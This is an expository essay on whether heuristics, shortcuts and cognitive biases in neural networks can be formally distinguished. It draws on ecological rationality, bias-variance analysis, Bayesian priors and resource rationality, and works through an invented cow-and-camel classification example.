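# Heuristics, shortcuts and cognitive biases in neural networks, and whether the differences can be formalised

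## What heuristic, shortcut and bias mean

A heuristic is a decision rule that uses only part of the available information, or only part of the computation a full solution would need, and is still right often enough to be useful. People use heuristics constantly, and so do neural networks, which learn their rules from examples instead of being programmed with them. For example, a network trained to name the animals in photographs may rely on the scenery behind the animal, since cows mostly stand on grass. A psychologist who studies judgement could call this rule a heuristic. A machine-learning engineer would more likely call it a shortcut, which is a learned rule that does well on data like the training data but fails on different data for the same task. Someone who noticed that the network keeps mistaking cows on beaches for camels might call it biased, by analogy with human cognitive biases,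 which are systematic, directional departures of judgements from a norm of correct reasoning.

The same rule can be called a heuristic, a shortcut or a bias, and it gives the same answer to every photograph whichever word is used. "Heuristic" is mild praise, "shortcut" implies a defect that should be fixed, and "bias" implies an error. Either the words differ in meaning because of some further fact, perhaps about the rule's surroundings, its origin or what its designers wanted from it, or the choice among them expresses only the speaker's attitude. Formalising the difference would mean stating that further fact precisely enough to check it on a real network.

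### How "heuristic" acquired its meanings

"Heuristic" comes from the Greek for "to find", and it did not originally imply error. *Heuristics, Concepts, and Cognitive Architecture* (Chow, 2011), a philosophy thesis that surveys how the term is used, begins the word's modern history with the mathematician George Pólya. For Pólya, heuristic was the study of how people discover solutions, and it produced advice such as drawing a diagram, restating the problem, or assuming you have the solution and working backwards.

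Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, introduced the idea of limited resources. Economists of his time reasoned about an agent who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. Simon wanted a conception of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity creatures actually have, which he called bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts his example of a chess player using the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by assuming the opponent makes the best replies. The player would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Instead of maximising, Simon proposed satisficing, which means going through the options and taking the first that reaches a level fixed in advance as good enough.

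According to Chow, Simon counted as a heuristic any component of a program that improves the program's capacity to find solutions in a reasonable time, and he explicitly rejected definitions that require a heuristic to fail on some problems. Some heuristics only rule out possibilities that could not have been solutions, which saves work without losing any solutions.

The word "heuristic" became associated with error through the work of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974), they argued that people reduce the hard task of assessing probabilities to simpler operations, and that these heuristics are "quite useful" but sometimes produce severe and systematic errors. They compared this to vision, where people judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. The rule has some validity, because more distant objects in any one scene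 do look less sharp. But people tend to overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. These errors arise because visibility changes the relation between sharpness and distance, while people keep applying the same rule.

Their best-known heuristic for judging probability is representativeness, in which people judge how likely a person is to belong to a group by how closely the person resembles the group's stereotype. To show that this leaves out the relative sizes of the groups, Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the probability that each one described an engineer and not a lawyer. One set of subjects was told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other set was told the reverse. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief in light of evidence,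 multiplies the odds before the evidence by the strength of the evidence. Both sets read the same sketch, so its strength cancels out, and their odds on "engineer" should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. The two sets gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch was written to be worthless as evidence, subjects put the probability at one half whichever group they had been told about, although they used the group's composition correctly when they had no sketch.

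This clearly demonstrates a departure from Bayes' rule, but how far it generalises is less certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in which subjects drew the descriptions blindly from an urn, so they could see that the draw was random. These subjects did not neglect the group's composition.

The method also shaped what later readers took "heuristic" to mean. Tversky and Kahneman subtitled their article in *Science* "Biases in judgments reveal some heuristics of thinking under uncertainty". They used errors to detect heuristics, much as researchers use visual illusions to study sight. A research programme that finds heuristics through their failures will accumulate a long list of failures, regardless of how the heuristics perform the rest of the time.

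Gigerenzer built a rival programme around the cases where heuristics work well. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. On the classical view, saving effort this way must reduce accuracy. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier reply that the assumptions behind supposedly rational methods often don't hold, so a heuristic's performance has to be tested. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, went further and claimed that a biased mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty more efficiently than one that doesn't. This claim is about particular rules in particular environments, and Gigerenzer's school writes its heuristics as explicit algorithms to test it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both schools accept that heuristics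 are biased but disagree about whether the bias is a sign of irrationality, which depends on the norm used to judge it. Kahneman and Tversky thought the dispute was merely terminological.

Chow found that authors use "heuristic" in divergent and sometimes contradictory ways. Many define it only as a procedure that does not guarantee the correct answer, or does not find the best one. Chow objects that hardly any procedure outside logic, mathematics and a few tidy puzzles offers such a guarantee, so the definition covers nearly everything anyone does and tells us nothing. The same objection applies to neural networks. No image classifier guarantees correct answers, so under this definition every entire classifier is a heuristic.

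Chow also denies that "heuristic" is in itself a term of praise or blame. One can describe a heuristic without saying whether anyone should have used it, which would require a theory of rationality. On his working definition, heuristics are cognitive procedures that aim at a good-enough result, need few cognitive resources and exploit the way information is structured. He excludes mere reflexes, such as flinching at a loud noise, because they involve no concepts. Gigerenzer extends the idea further, to the rules wasps use to place the cells of their nests. It is hard to say whether a network that answers "cow" to green pixels uses a heuristic in Chow's sense, because that depends on whether the network has anything that counts as a concept.

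"Shortcut" is even more confusing, because psychologists use it to describe something useful, while machine learning researchers use it for a fault. Psychologists often define a heuristic as a "mental shortcut", and Chow likewise describes the common understanding of heuristics as "shortcut procedures".

One way to separate the terms is to reserve "heuristic" for a rule and "bias" for the errors it produces. *Heuristics & Biases*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research into making AI systems safe, draws this distinction. It describes a heuristic as a shortcut that may or may not give an accurate answer, and a bias as always wrong. Its example is the availability heuristic, the practice of giving more weight to whatever comes to mind more readily, which is not itself a bias but gives rise to biases. The distinction is sensible, but it does not separate heuristics from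 shortcuts, since both are rules, and it does not settle how many errors, or what kind, make a rule a bad one. It also conflicts with Gigerenzer and Brighton's view that a bias can be an advantage, though part of that conflict is over what "bias" means.

### Three senses of "bias"

In psychology, "bias" means cognitive bias, which, as described above, is a systematic departure from a norm. For example, the subjects who ignored the proportion of engineers in the group departed from the norm of Bayes' rule.

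In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. Five points on a straight line also lie on infinitely many curves, and a learner that draws the line has an inductive bias towards straightness. A learner with no such preference could fit the five points but would have no basis for predicting a sixth, so this kind of bias is not an error.

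Statistical bias is the gap between a learner's average prediction, over all the training samples it might have received, and the true value. If *r*(*x*) is the true value for a case *x*, and *h*(*x*) is the learner's prediction, which varies with the sample, then

Bias = *r*(*x*) − E[*h*(*x*)],

where E stands for the average over possible samples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who predicts 7 every time because 7 is a lucky number. The prediction never varies from sample to sample, but its bias is likely to be very large. When one scores predictions by their squared error, the expected error is the square of the bias plus the variance (how much the prediction moves about from one sample to the next) plus noise that no method can remove. A learner can therefore gain overall by accepting some bias in return for less variance, and Gigerenzer and Brighton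 have this kind of bias in mind when they recommend it. The simple sum does not carry over to tasks where an answer is just right or wrong. There, as the same article notes, bias and variance combine in a more complicated way.

A system can be biased in one sense without being biased in another. A strong preference for simple rules is an inductive bias and may produce statistical bias, but we cannot tell from either whether the resulting answers depart from any norm of reasoning.

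### What a network learns from

A neural network has many adjustable values, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples, the training data. Engineers then measure the network's performance on test data, which are examples that were not used in training. The test data usually come from the same source as the training data, often from one collection split at random. A good test score shows that the network has not simply memorised its examples, but it does not show that the network will work on photographs from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a change between the cases a network was trained on and the cases it later encounters. People encounter such shifts too, as when a clear day turns foggy.

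For any fixed distribution of cases and fixed information about each case, the Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule that makes the fewest errors on average. It chooses the most probable answer given that information, so it can still be wrong when the information is misleading. Because the probabilities depend on the distribution, a rule can be Bayes-optimal for one source of photographs and poor for another.

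### The cow-and-camel example

We can compare the proposed definitions by applying each one to the same small, invented example. A network must decide whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, and the two animals are equally common. Each photograph contains two cues, the animal's shape and the background, and each cue points to either "cow" or "camel". A cue is a piece of information that helps to predict the answer (machine-learning papers say "feature").

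Shape gives the right answer in 90% of photographs, wherever they were taken. It fails in the rest because, for example, the animal is half hidden or facing away. Background gives the right answer in 95% of ordinary photographs, where cows stand on grass and camels on sand, but in only 10% of photographs from a certain zoo, which keeps most of its camels on grass and most of its cows on sand. These rates are the same for cows and camels. Within each class, the two cues err independently, so a misleading background makes a misleading shape neither more nor less likely. In a variant of the example, background is right in only 85% of ordinary photographs, and the rest is unchanged. All of these numbers are made up for illustration.

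Multiplying the rates gives the share of photographs in which each combination occurs.

| Share of photographs | Ordinary | Zoo | Ordinary, in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 85.5% | 9% | 76.5% |
| Only background right | 9.5% | 1% | 8.5% |
| Only shape right | 4.5% | 81% | 13.5% |
| Both cues wrong | 0.5% | 9% | 1.5% |

The network has learned to use only the background. It labels any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel, so it is right on 95% of ordinary photographs and 10% of zoo photographs. In the variant, it is right on 85% of ordinary photographs. A rule that used only shape would be right on 90% of photographs in all three cases.

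Combining the cues scores no higher than using the better cue alone. Of every 1,000 ordinary photographs, the cues disagree on 140, and background is right on 95 of those. The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore follows background whenever the cues disagree and scores 95%, the same as the network. In the variant, the cues disagree on 220 of every 1,000, and shape is right on 135 of those, so the best rule follows shape and scores 90%. In the zoo, the best possible score is also the 90% that shape achieves.

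Formalising the difference between heuristics, shortcuts and biases would require a definition that sorts such cases. Two people who independently applied it to the network, the two sources of photographs and the variant should reach the same answer, without first having to decide whether they approve of the rule.

The defining property would also have to be measurable on a network, and the example shows why that is difficult. A second network could register both cues and weigh them perfectly for ordinary photographs. It would give the same answer as the background-follower to every photograph, in the zoo as well as outside it, and would differ only in being more confident when the cues agree. A network that ignores one cue therefore cannot be distinguished from one that uses both by their answers alone.

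Lastly, the account would have to define when a heuristic becomes a bias. The background rule stays the same when the camera moves from the meadow to the zoo. If the rule is a heuristic in the meadow and a bias in the zoo, the definition has to specify which quantity changed and how much it must change before the rule counts as a bias.

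## The view that a heuristic is a rule that fits its environment

Ecological rationality is the view that a decision rule succeeds in environments whose structure suits it and fails in others. No rule is good or bad in itself, so anyone who evaluates one has to specify an environment. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of a baseball player running to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of their gaze at the ball constant, which takes them to where it lands. They don't need to know the ball's speed or spin, or the wind. The same rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat.

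On this view, a heuristic becomes a bias when it is used in an environment it doesn't fit. The background rule is a heuristic in the meadow, which it fits, but produces bias in the zoo. A definition also has to say what fitting an environment means and how to measure it. Gigerenzer's school has done this in detail for two rules, take-the-best and tallying.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Both rules predict which of two objects has the higher value on some scale, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The cues are yes-or-no facts about each city, for example whether it is a state capital or has a soccer team in the top league. A cue discriminates between two cities when the answer is yes for one and no for the other. Its validity is the share of those pairs in which it points to the right city:

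*v* = (number of correct inferences using the cue) ÷ (number of possible inferences using the cue).

Take-the-best has three steps:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue that discriminates between the two cities.
3. Choose the city that this cue favours.

Tallying counts how many cues favour each city and chooses the city with the higher count. Suppose three cues have validities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the first favours one city while the other two favour its rival. Take-the-best chooses the first city without using the other two cues. Tallying chooses the rival, because it gives every cue the same weight. Neither rule accounts for overlap between cues. If most capitals have a top-league team, knowing that a capital has one adds little information, but tallying still counts both cues.

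Multiple linear regression, a standard statistical method for such tasks, uses all of this information. It chooses the cue weights that minimise the squared error on the training data, which takes account of both predictive value and overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison by Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein on 20 datasets, with tasks such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the training data best, but on new cases both heuristics were more accurate on average, even though take-the-best used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression.

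Take-the-best has also outperformed neural networks. Chater and colleagues compared it on the city problem with a three-layer network and several other flexible methods. Take-the-best matched or beat the other methods when the training sample contained up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when it contained more. But the test cases included the training cities, which favoured methods that overfit, meaning that they learn accidents of the training sample as well as the real pattern. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. These were small networks learning from small tables of facts, so the result is weak evidence about a modern image classifier trained on millions of photographs.

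### How ignoring information can reduce error

The explanation lies in the way expected squared error divides into squared statistical bias, variance and noise. In the same symbols as before, with *y* for the outcome someone actually observes, the sum is

E[(*y* − *h*(*x*))²] = (*r*(*x*) − E[*h*(*x*)])² + E[(*h*(*x*) − E[*h*(*x*)])²] + noise.

A flexible method can represent almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but its predictions change a lot from one small sample to the next. The predictions of a rule that ignores part of the data change less. The rule has lower total error whenever the variance it avoids is larger than the squared bias it adds.

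For example, suppose someone estimates the average height of a population from *n* people picked at random, and heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The sample average has no statistical bias, but its variance is 100/*n*. Someone else ignores the sample and always guesses the same height, which is 2 cm off. This fixed guess has no variance and a squared bias of 4, so its expected squared error is 4. The sample average has an expected squared error of 5 with 20 people, which is worse than the fixed guess, and 1 with 100 people, which is better. The two methods have the same expected squared error at 25 people.

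Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, found the same reversal in real data on 15 burglaries committed by one person in Baltimore County. One method predicts that the burglar lives at the average position of the crimes. The other assumes that burglars offend less often the further they are from home, and calculates the most probable address. Given all 15 crimes, the second method located the home almost exactly, while the first missed it by about 1.5 km. Given fewer than nine crimes, the simple average was more accurate. It was badly biased for this burglar, but its predictions varied little between samples.

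Take-the-best gains its advantage in the same way. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that recalculates each cue's validity using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. The greedy version takes account of overlap between cues, but it requires more estimates from the same data. Take-the-best did better than the greedy version in one artificial environment and worse in another. It had no statistical bias in either, and the difference came almost entirely from variance. So a rule's fit to its environment depends on whether its assumptions are true there, how many examples the learner has seen, and which other rules the learner could have used.

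### Heuristics as extreme priors

Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that a learner can predict better with less information. A critic could accept their results but reject this conclusion, because regression may be a poor example of what a learner can do with full information. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) develop this criticism mathematically in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They show that Bayesian inference turns into tallying or take-the-best when certain priors become infinitely strong. A prior is what a Bayesian reasoner believes before seeing the data, and the stronger it is, the more data it takes to change that belief.

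The derivation for tallying starts from ridge regression, a variant of linear regression that penalises large weights. Each cue takes the value +1 if it favours the left-hand option, −1 if it favours the right-hand option and 0 if it doesn't discriminate. With the cues in a matrix *X*, the outcomes in a vector *y* and the weights in a vector *w*, ridge regression minimises

‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + θ‖*w*‖².

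The first term measures how badly the weights fit the training data, and θ sets the size of the penalty. This gives the same weights as Bayesian inference with a prior in which each weight is normally distributed with mean zero and variance η². θ equals σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so a small η means a strong prior.

Parpart and colleagues then assume that the reasoner knows each cue's direction in advance, for example that a higher league position never makes a soccer team less likely to win. They therefore keep only the half of the normal distribution on the correct side of zero, which gives what they call the half-ridge model. As η approaches zero, all the weights shrink towards zero. But a choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so one can divide them all by η to get *u* = *w*/η. The fit term becomes ‖*y* − η*Xu*‖², which depends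 less and less on *u* as η shrinks. In the limit the data have no influence, and every rescaled weight keeps its prior average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, with the sign of its cue. The model then gives every cue the same weight and adds them up, which is the tallying heuristic. When η is very large, the model is ordinary regression except that the weights must keep their known signs.

Take-the-best requires a second model, which makes one copy of the outcome for each cue and lets every cue help predict every copy. The prior penalises only the weights that connect a cue to another cue's copy. When the prior is infinitely strong, each cue predicts only its own copy, with a weight that corresponds to its validity. A separate decision rule that follows the largest prediction then gives take-the-best, while a majority vote gives tallying. The prior therefore explains why both heuristics ignore overlap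 between cues, but Parpart and colleagues had to add reliance on a single cue as a separate assumption.

Each model spans a continuum from a heuristic to regression, so one can test which point on it predicts best. Parpart and colleagues did this on the 20 datasets from the earlier comparison. In the half-ridge model, a prior of intermediate strength beat tallying on every dataset and at every training size. Ordinary regression also beat tallying in these simulations, because the model received the correct cue directions in advance. The heuristics' advantage over regression returned when both learned the directions from the data. The second model also performed best at intermediate strengths on all 20 datasets.

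A reanalysis of one of the datasets, on house prices, shows how the older results arose. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training cases and worse after 100. Regression has effectively no prior, so it overfits small samples, while take-the-best has an infinitely strong prior that stops it from learning how the cues overlap, however many houses it is trained on. As the prior grew stronger, accuracy peaked and then fell, so ignoring information is not an advantage in itself. Parpart and colleagues conclude that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments.

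A follow-up, *Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2022), gives more direct evidence that the content of the assumptions matters. Ridge regression pulls all the weights towards zero, which amounts to assuming that no cue predicts anything. The follow-up instead pulled them towards the weights of tallying or take-the-best, training on 50 pairs from each of the same 20 datasets. Under a very heavy penalty, ridge regression fell to chance, while the models with heuristic priors remained accurate at every penalty tested. A prior made by shuffling the regression weights among the cues was not reliable in this way. A strong prior is useful only if it resembles the environment, as ecological rationality would predict.

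Gigerenzer and Brighton can reply that they claimed only that more information or computation often does harm beyond some point, not that using the least information is always best. They even cited ridge regression as a method that gains by accepting some bias. This reply is fair, but it does not defend their further claim that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no extra effort. An intermediate model that beats the heuristic on all 20 datasets counts against that claim. They could still defend heuristics on the grounds that they take less computation, but that is a different argument.

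Brighton makes the other, stronger reply. Choosing the right prior requires knowing the environment's probabilities, and in many real problems nobody knows them. He therefore compares a rule with its actual alternatives rather than with an ideal solution. In the height example, someone could mix the sample average with the fixed guess. With 20 people, the best mixture gives the sample average a weight of 4/9 and has an expected squared error of about 2.2, well below either method alone. But finding that weight requires knowing that the guess is 2 cm off, and someone who gives the sample average a weight above 8/9 does worse than someone who uses the fixed guess alone.

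This reply limits what Parpart and colleagues have shown but doesn't overturn it. Their datasets came from real problems, and intermediate priors still predicted new cases best, so the advantage doesn't depend on an invented probability model. However, their curves show that a better prior strength exists for each dataset, and a learner would still have to find it. For defining "heuristic", the continuum matters more than which method predicts best. If a rule can ignore a cue completely, almost completely or only slightly, there is no natural point at which it stops being a heuristic. But one can measure how well the rule's assumptions match an environment, and both sides agree that this match explains its success.

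### The background rule as a heuristic

In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) apply this reasoning to neural networks. They discuss a network that classified one hospital's chest X-rays correctly by relying on a metal token in the scans, then failed on images from a new hospital. Another network recognises cows on meadows but not on beaches. They suggest that such shortcuts are the artificial counterpart of the one-cue rules that animals use, and that they are ecologically rational in the training environment. They blame the experimenters for supplying too narrow a dataset. They still think that researchers should aim for networks with a more thorough understanding.

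The argument works for the cow-and-camel network, but for a different reason than it does for take-the-best. Take-the-best beat regression because samples were small. The background rule doesn't depend on small samples, because in the meadow the background is the better cue and would still be after a million photographs. Fabi and Hagendorff can therefore appeal to the match between rule and environment, but the statistical case for ignoring information gives them little support here.

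In the example, both cues always point to one animal or the other, so they always discriminate. Take-the-best, adapted to this task, would rank background first (0.95) and shape second (0.90). It would never reach the shape, so it is identical to the network's rule. Tallying would guess whenever the cues disagreed, so it would be right on 92.5% of ordinary photographs and 50% of zoo photographs.

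Gigerenzer and Brighton report an exact condition for when relying on one cue is the best policy. If the cues err independently, take-the-best is optimal when each cue's odds of being right exceed the product of the odds of all the cues ranked below it. Background has odds of 19 to 1 in the meadow and shape has odds of 9 to 1, so the condition holds. It would fail with a third cue that was right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, because shape and the third cue together would have odds of 36 to 1. When both disagreed with the background, it would be better to follow them.

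Now suppose that a share *p* of the photographs come from zoos like the one in the example and the rest are ordinary. The background rule's accuracy is

0.95(1 − *p*) + 0.10*p* = 0.95 − 0.85*p*.

The shape rule's accuracy stays at 0.90, so the two rules are equally accurate when 0.85*p* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1/17, or about 5.9%. No rule based on the two cues does better than following the background when *p* is below this value, and the best rule follows the shape when *p* is above it. Ecological rationality can therefore be used to specify both what changes when the camera moves to the zoo, which is *p*, and the value it must pass before the heuristic becomes a source of bias, which is 5.9%. In the variant where background is right on only 85% of ordinary photographs, the heuristic is less accurate than the shape rule even when *p* is zero.

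This threshold is precise, but the rule makes the same systematic mistake on both sides of it, calling a cow on sand a camel. The threshold marks where these mistakes begin to outnumber the ones the rule avoids by not relying on shape. Accuracy declines smoothly, from 90.75% when *p* is 5% to 89.05% when *p* is 7%, so the change from "heuristic" to "bias" can mark a very small difference in performance.

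The threshold also depends on what the rule is compared with. The background rule does better than a network that could use shape only until *p* reaches 5.9%, but it does better than random guessing, which is right half the time, until *p* reaches about 53%. If shape is too hard for a particular network to learn, random guessing may be the fairer comparison. Brighton accepts this dependence, since he holds that a rule can only be more or less rational than its competitors in a given environment.

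### Which environment counts

The more serious objection is that whether a rule fits its environment depends on which environment one chooses, and a neural network has at least three candidates: the training set, the test set and the place where people use it. An animal usually learns and applies its rules in much the same surroundings, but people choose each of a network's environments separately, and these can differ widely.

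Fabi and Hagendorff take a network's environment to be the one it was trained in. If this means the training set itself, the test is far too easy to pass, since a network that memorised every training photograph would fit it perfectly. Gigerenzer and Brighton could not accept this reading, because their argument depends on the difference between fitting known data and predicting new cases. The environment therefore has to be at least the wider source from which the training photographs came.

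A test set drawn from that source would measure this kind of fit, but it may not distinguish between very different rules. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with this arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when location no longer indicated the answer, which showed that it had learned the locations and not the shapes. Rules based on location and shape fit the original environment equally well, because both are always right there. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nothing in the training data indicated which rule the designers intended. This supports Fabi and Hagendorff's decision to blame the dataset, but it also means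 that an engineer cannot determine which rule a network has learned by measuring its fit to the source of the training data.

Engineers can instead build a test set that includes images whose cues conflict, as Geirhos and colleagues did. For the cow-and-camel network, they might include equal numbers of ordinary and zoo photographs. The background rule would then be right on 52.5% of them, compared with 90% for the shape rule. But the engineers chose this mix, and a different one would lead to a different judgement of the same network.

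The environment where a rule is used seems closest to the spirit of the view, whose advocates judge rules by their success in the world. But the people judging a rule may not know what that environment is like. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, raises this problem for ecological rationality in general. A rule succeeds only if someone applies it in the right environment, yet environments change, and the features that determine success are often hidden. Advocates offer guidelines, such as using take-the-best when cues overlap heavily and differ widely in validity. Schurz reports that he and Thorn constructed environments in which the guideline about overlap fails in both directions. He also argues that simple rules for choosing the best method in each environment would together form a single strategy that is best everywhere, and the view denies that such a strategy exists.

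Researchers can also try to construct the environment explicitly. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) uses a large language model to generate realistic problems and trains a neural network to solve them, aiming to model how people learn and decide without first formally describing their world. The environment is then a definite collection of problems that other researchers could examine. But any judgement about whether a rule fits people's environment would still depend on how closely the generated problems resemble the ones people face.

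A defender of ecological rationality can accept the objection and call a rule a heuristic only relative to a stated environment and stated alternatives. Two people who agreed on both would reach the same verdict on the cow-and-camel network by calculation, whether or not they approved of its rule. However, someone who knew only the network could not classify it, because identical copies would be a heuristic for a farmer and a source of bias for a zookeeper.

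## The view that a heuristic is the best use of limited computation

A slightly less accurate rule can be the better choice if it saves enough time, memory or effort. This defence of heuristics does not require them to predict better than complex methods, and it is the starting point of resource rationality. Lieder (2020), who wanted a theory that could account for cognitive biases, redefines human rationality as thinking with the strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing capacity. By this definition, a good heuristic is the best rule that a limited system could have used. Some of its errors result from saving resources, and a bias is a fault only if the system had enough resources to use a better rule.

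### The formula

This view comes from artificial intelligence, where the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian worked with a standard called bounded optimality. A program is bounded optimal if it performs at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. A chess program with one minute per move therefore has to match the best program that finishes within a minute, not a complete minimax search. Some program always meets this standard, even if no machine can play perfectly.

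Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the standard to single decisions. Out of all the heuristics that a given brain can execute, the optimal one maximises

E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, ρ, λ)].

Here *u* measures how good the resulting judgement or decision is, *t* is the time the heuristic takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it occupies, and λ is the value each unit of those resources would have produced elsewhere per unit of time. Both averages depend on the environment and on what the person already believes.

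For example, suppose someone has an hour to answer quiz questions worth one point each. A careful method takes 12 seconds per question and is right 90% of the time, while a quick one takes 10 seconds and is right 80% of the time. With the careful method, the player answers 300 questions and earns 270 points on average. With the quick one, the player answers 360 and earns 288. The quick method is wrong twice as often, but it is the better use of the hour because the player can spend the two seconds saved on each question answering more questions.

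Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already mostly solved this problem and left people with simple rules. People therefore don't have to solve it before each decision, which would itself take a lot of thought. Training would do the same for a neural network. Lieder and Griffiths also give a version of the formula for a mind with limited information about its environment. It selects the heuristic that does best on average across the environments that might be the real one, given that information.

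### Thinking as a series of decisions

To calculate the optimal heuristic, one has to specify which computations are possible and what each one does. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, do this with a metalevel Markov decision process, which treats thinking as a series of choices about what to compute next. It has four parts:

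- the beliefs that the decision maker could hold;
- the computations it could perform;
- a model of how each computation changes its beliefs;
- a reward function, which charges for each computation and pays out the expected utility of the final decision.

A heuristic is then a rule that specifies what to compute in each state of belief. The value of performing computation *c* in belief state *b* is

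*Q*(*b*, *c*) = E[*r*(*b*, *c*, *b*′) + max *Q*(*b*′, *c*′)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *b*′ is the belief that results, and the maximum runs over every next step *c*′. The optimal heuristic always takes the step with the highest value, which may be to stop thinking and act.

The variant of the cow-and-camel example in which background is right in 85% of photographs and shape in 90% can be solved by hand. Suppose that reading the background carries no penalty and reading the shape carries a penalty *k*, measured in correct answers. A network that stops after reading the background is right 85% of the time. If it also reads the shape and follows it whenever the cues disagree, it is right 90% of the time, for a value of 0.90 − *k*. If *k* is more than 0.05, the 85% rule is the better choice, although it is less accurate. If reading the background also carries a penalty, *k* is the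 difference between the two penalties.

In the original example, where the background is right in 95% of ordinary photographs, reading the shape never changes the best answer, so it isn't worth any extra computation. Accounting for this computation also raises the threshold for zoo photographs. When a share *p* of the photographs come from the zoo, the shape rule is ahead by 0.85*p* − 0.05, and the background rule remains the better choice until this lead exceeds *k*. Setting *k* to 0.05 therefore doubles the threshold from 1/17 to 2/17, or about 11.8%.

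However, the computation saved by not reading shape does not always justify the background rule. In the zoo, background indicates the wrong animal in 90% of photographs. A network could reverse the rule, calling animals on grass camels and animals on sand cows, and be right 90% of the time there without reading shape. Once more than about 53% of the photographs come from the zoo, the reversed rule is more accurate than the original and uses the same amount of computation. The original rule is then a fault, however much computation reading shape takes. But a network that had only ever seen the meadow would have no evidence for reversing its rule, and under the limited-information version of the formula the background rule would probably still be its best option. Lieder and Griffiths' two formulas can therefore give opposite results for the same network, because one evaluates it by its actual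 environment and the other by the information it has.

Callaway and colleagues used their method to build a computer tutor that teaches people better planning strategies, and tested whether the tutor's feedback improved people's decisions. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps to collect hidden rewards. They paid $1 for each reward they uncovered, and this fee stood in for the effort of thinking ahead. The first step could gain or lose up to $4, the second up to $8 and the third up to $48. The optimal heuristic is to start by uncovering the possible final rewards and, as soon as a $48 appears, to head there without checking anything on the way. Even the worst route to a $48 yields $36, and no route to a smaller final reward can yield more.

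On a scale where random moves score 0 and optimal play scores 100, people who practised without feedback scored 77. People who received the tutor's feedback on which rewards they chose to uncover scored 94, while feedback on their moves alone did not help. Everyone paid the same fee per click, so the fee doesn't explain most of the shortfall without feedback. Those participants weren't using the best heuristic available at that fee, because they hadn't found it. Discovering a heuristic may also take effort that the fee doesn't include, but someone who already knows the errors can easily add such a factor to explain them.

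### Human biases as the price of economy

Lieder and Griffiths turn the formula into a research programme with five steps. A researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind solves, assumes which algorithms the mind could use and how much computation each one takes, derives the best of these algorithms, compares its predictions with people's behaviour, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match.

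One of their examples is probability matching. Suppose one of two buttons pays out each time, and 70% of the time it is the left one. Always pressing left wins 70% of the time. People often press left only about 70% of the time, which wins 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). To explain this, Edward Vul and colleagues proposed that people decide by imagining outcomes. Someone who imagines a single outcome and acts on it will match the probabilities. Vul and colleagues calculated that imagining one outcome is optimal when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. The optimal number rises with the stakes, and in other experiments people moved from matching towards the better button when they were paid more.

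Lieder and Griffiths give a similar explanation of anchoring, the tendency for people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess. Each adjustment from that guess takes time, so it can be rational to stop before reaching the best estimate. Many anchoring biases are consistent with people choosing the number of adjustments that best balances speed and accuracy.

People do not always fit the model. When they earn points by making quick visual judgements, they gather more evidence than is optimal. In one set of planning problems, their choices of what to think about achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and matched the optimal strategy in about 55% of cases. Researchers can therefore use resource rationality to measure how far people fall short of the best use of their limited computation.

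### Neural networks on a budget

Researchers have tested the same idea on networks by restricting them and observing which errors appear. They usually start with meta-learning, training a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) explains why this leads towards Bayesian inference. In its example, a biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the next. The average is 14.3 cm, but if most species are around 10 cm long, the best prediction is lower, about 13.8 cm with the spreads the paper assumes. Averaged over all species, no method makes better probabilistic predictions than Bayesian inference, so training on enough simulated species pushes a network towards imitating it. Training may not succeed, but in practice such networks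 often come close.

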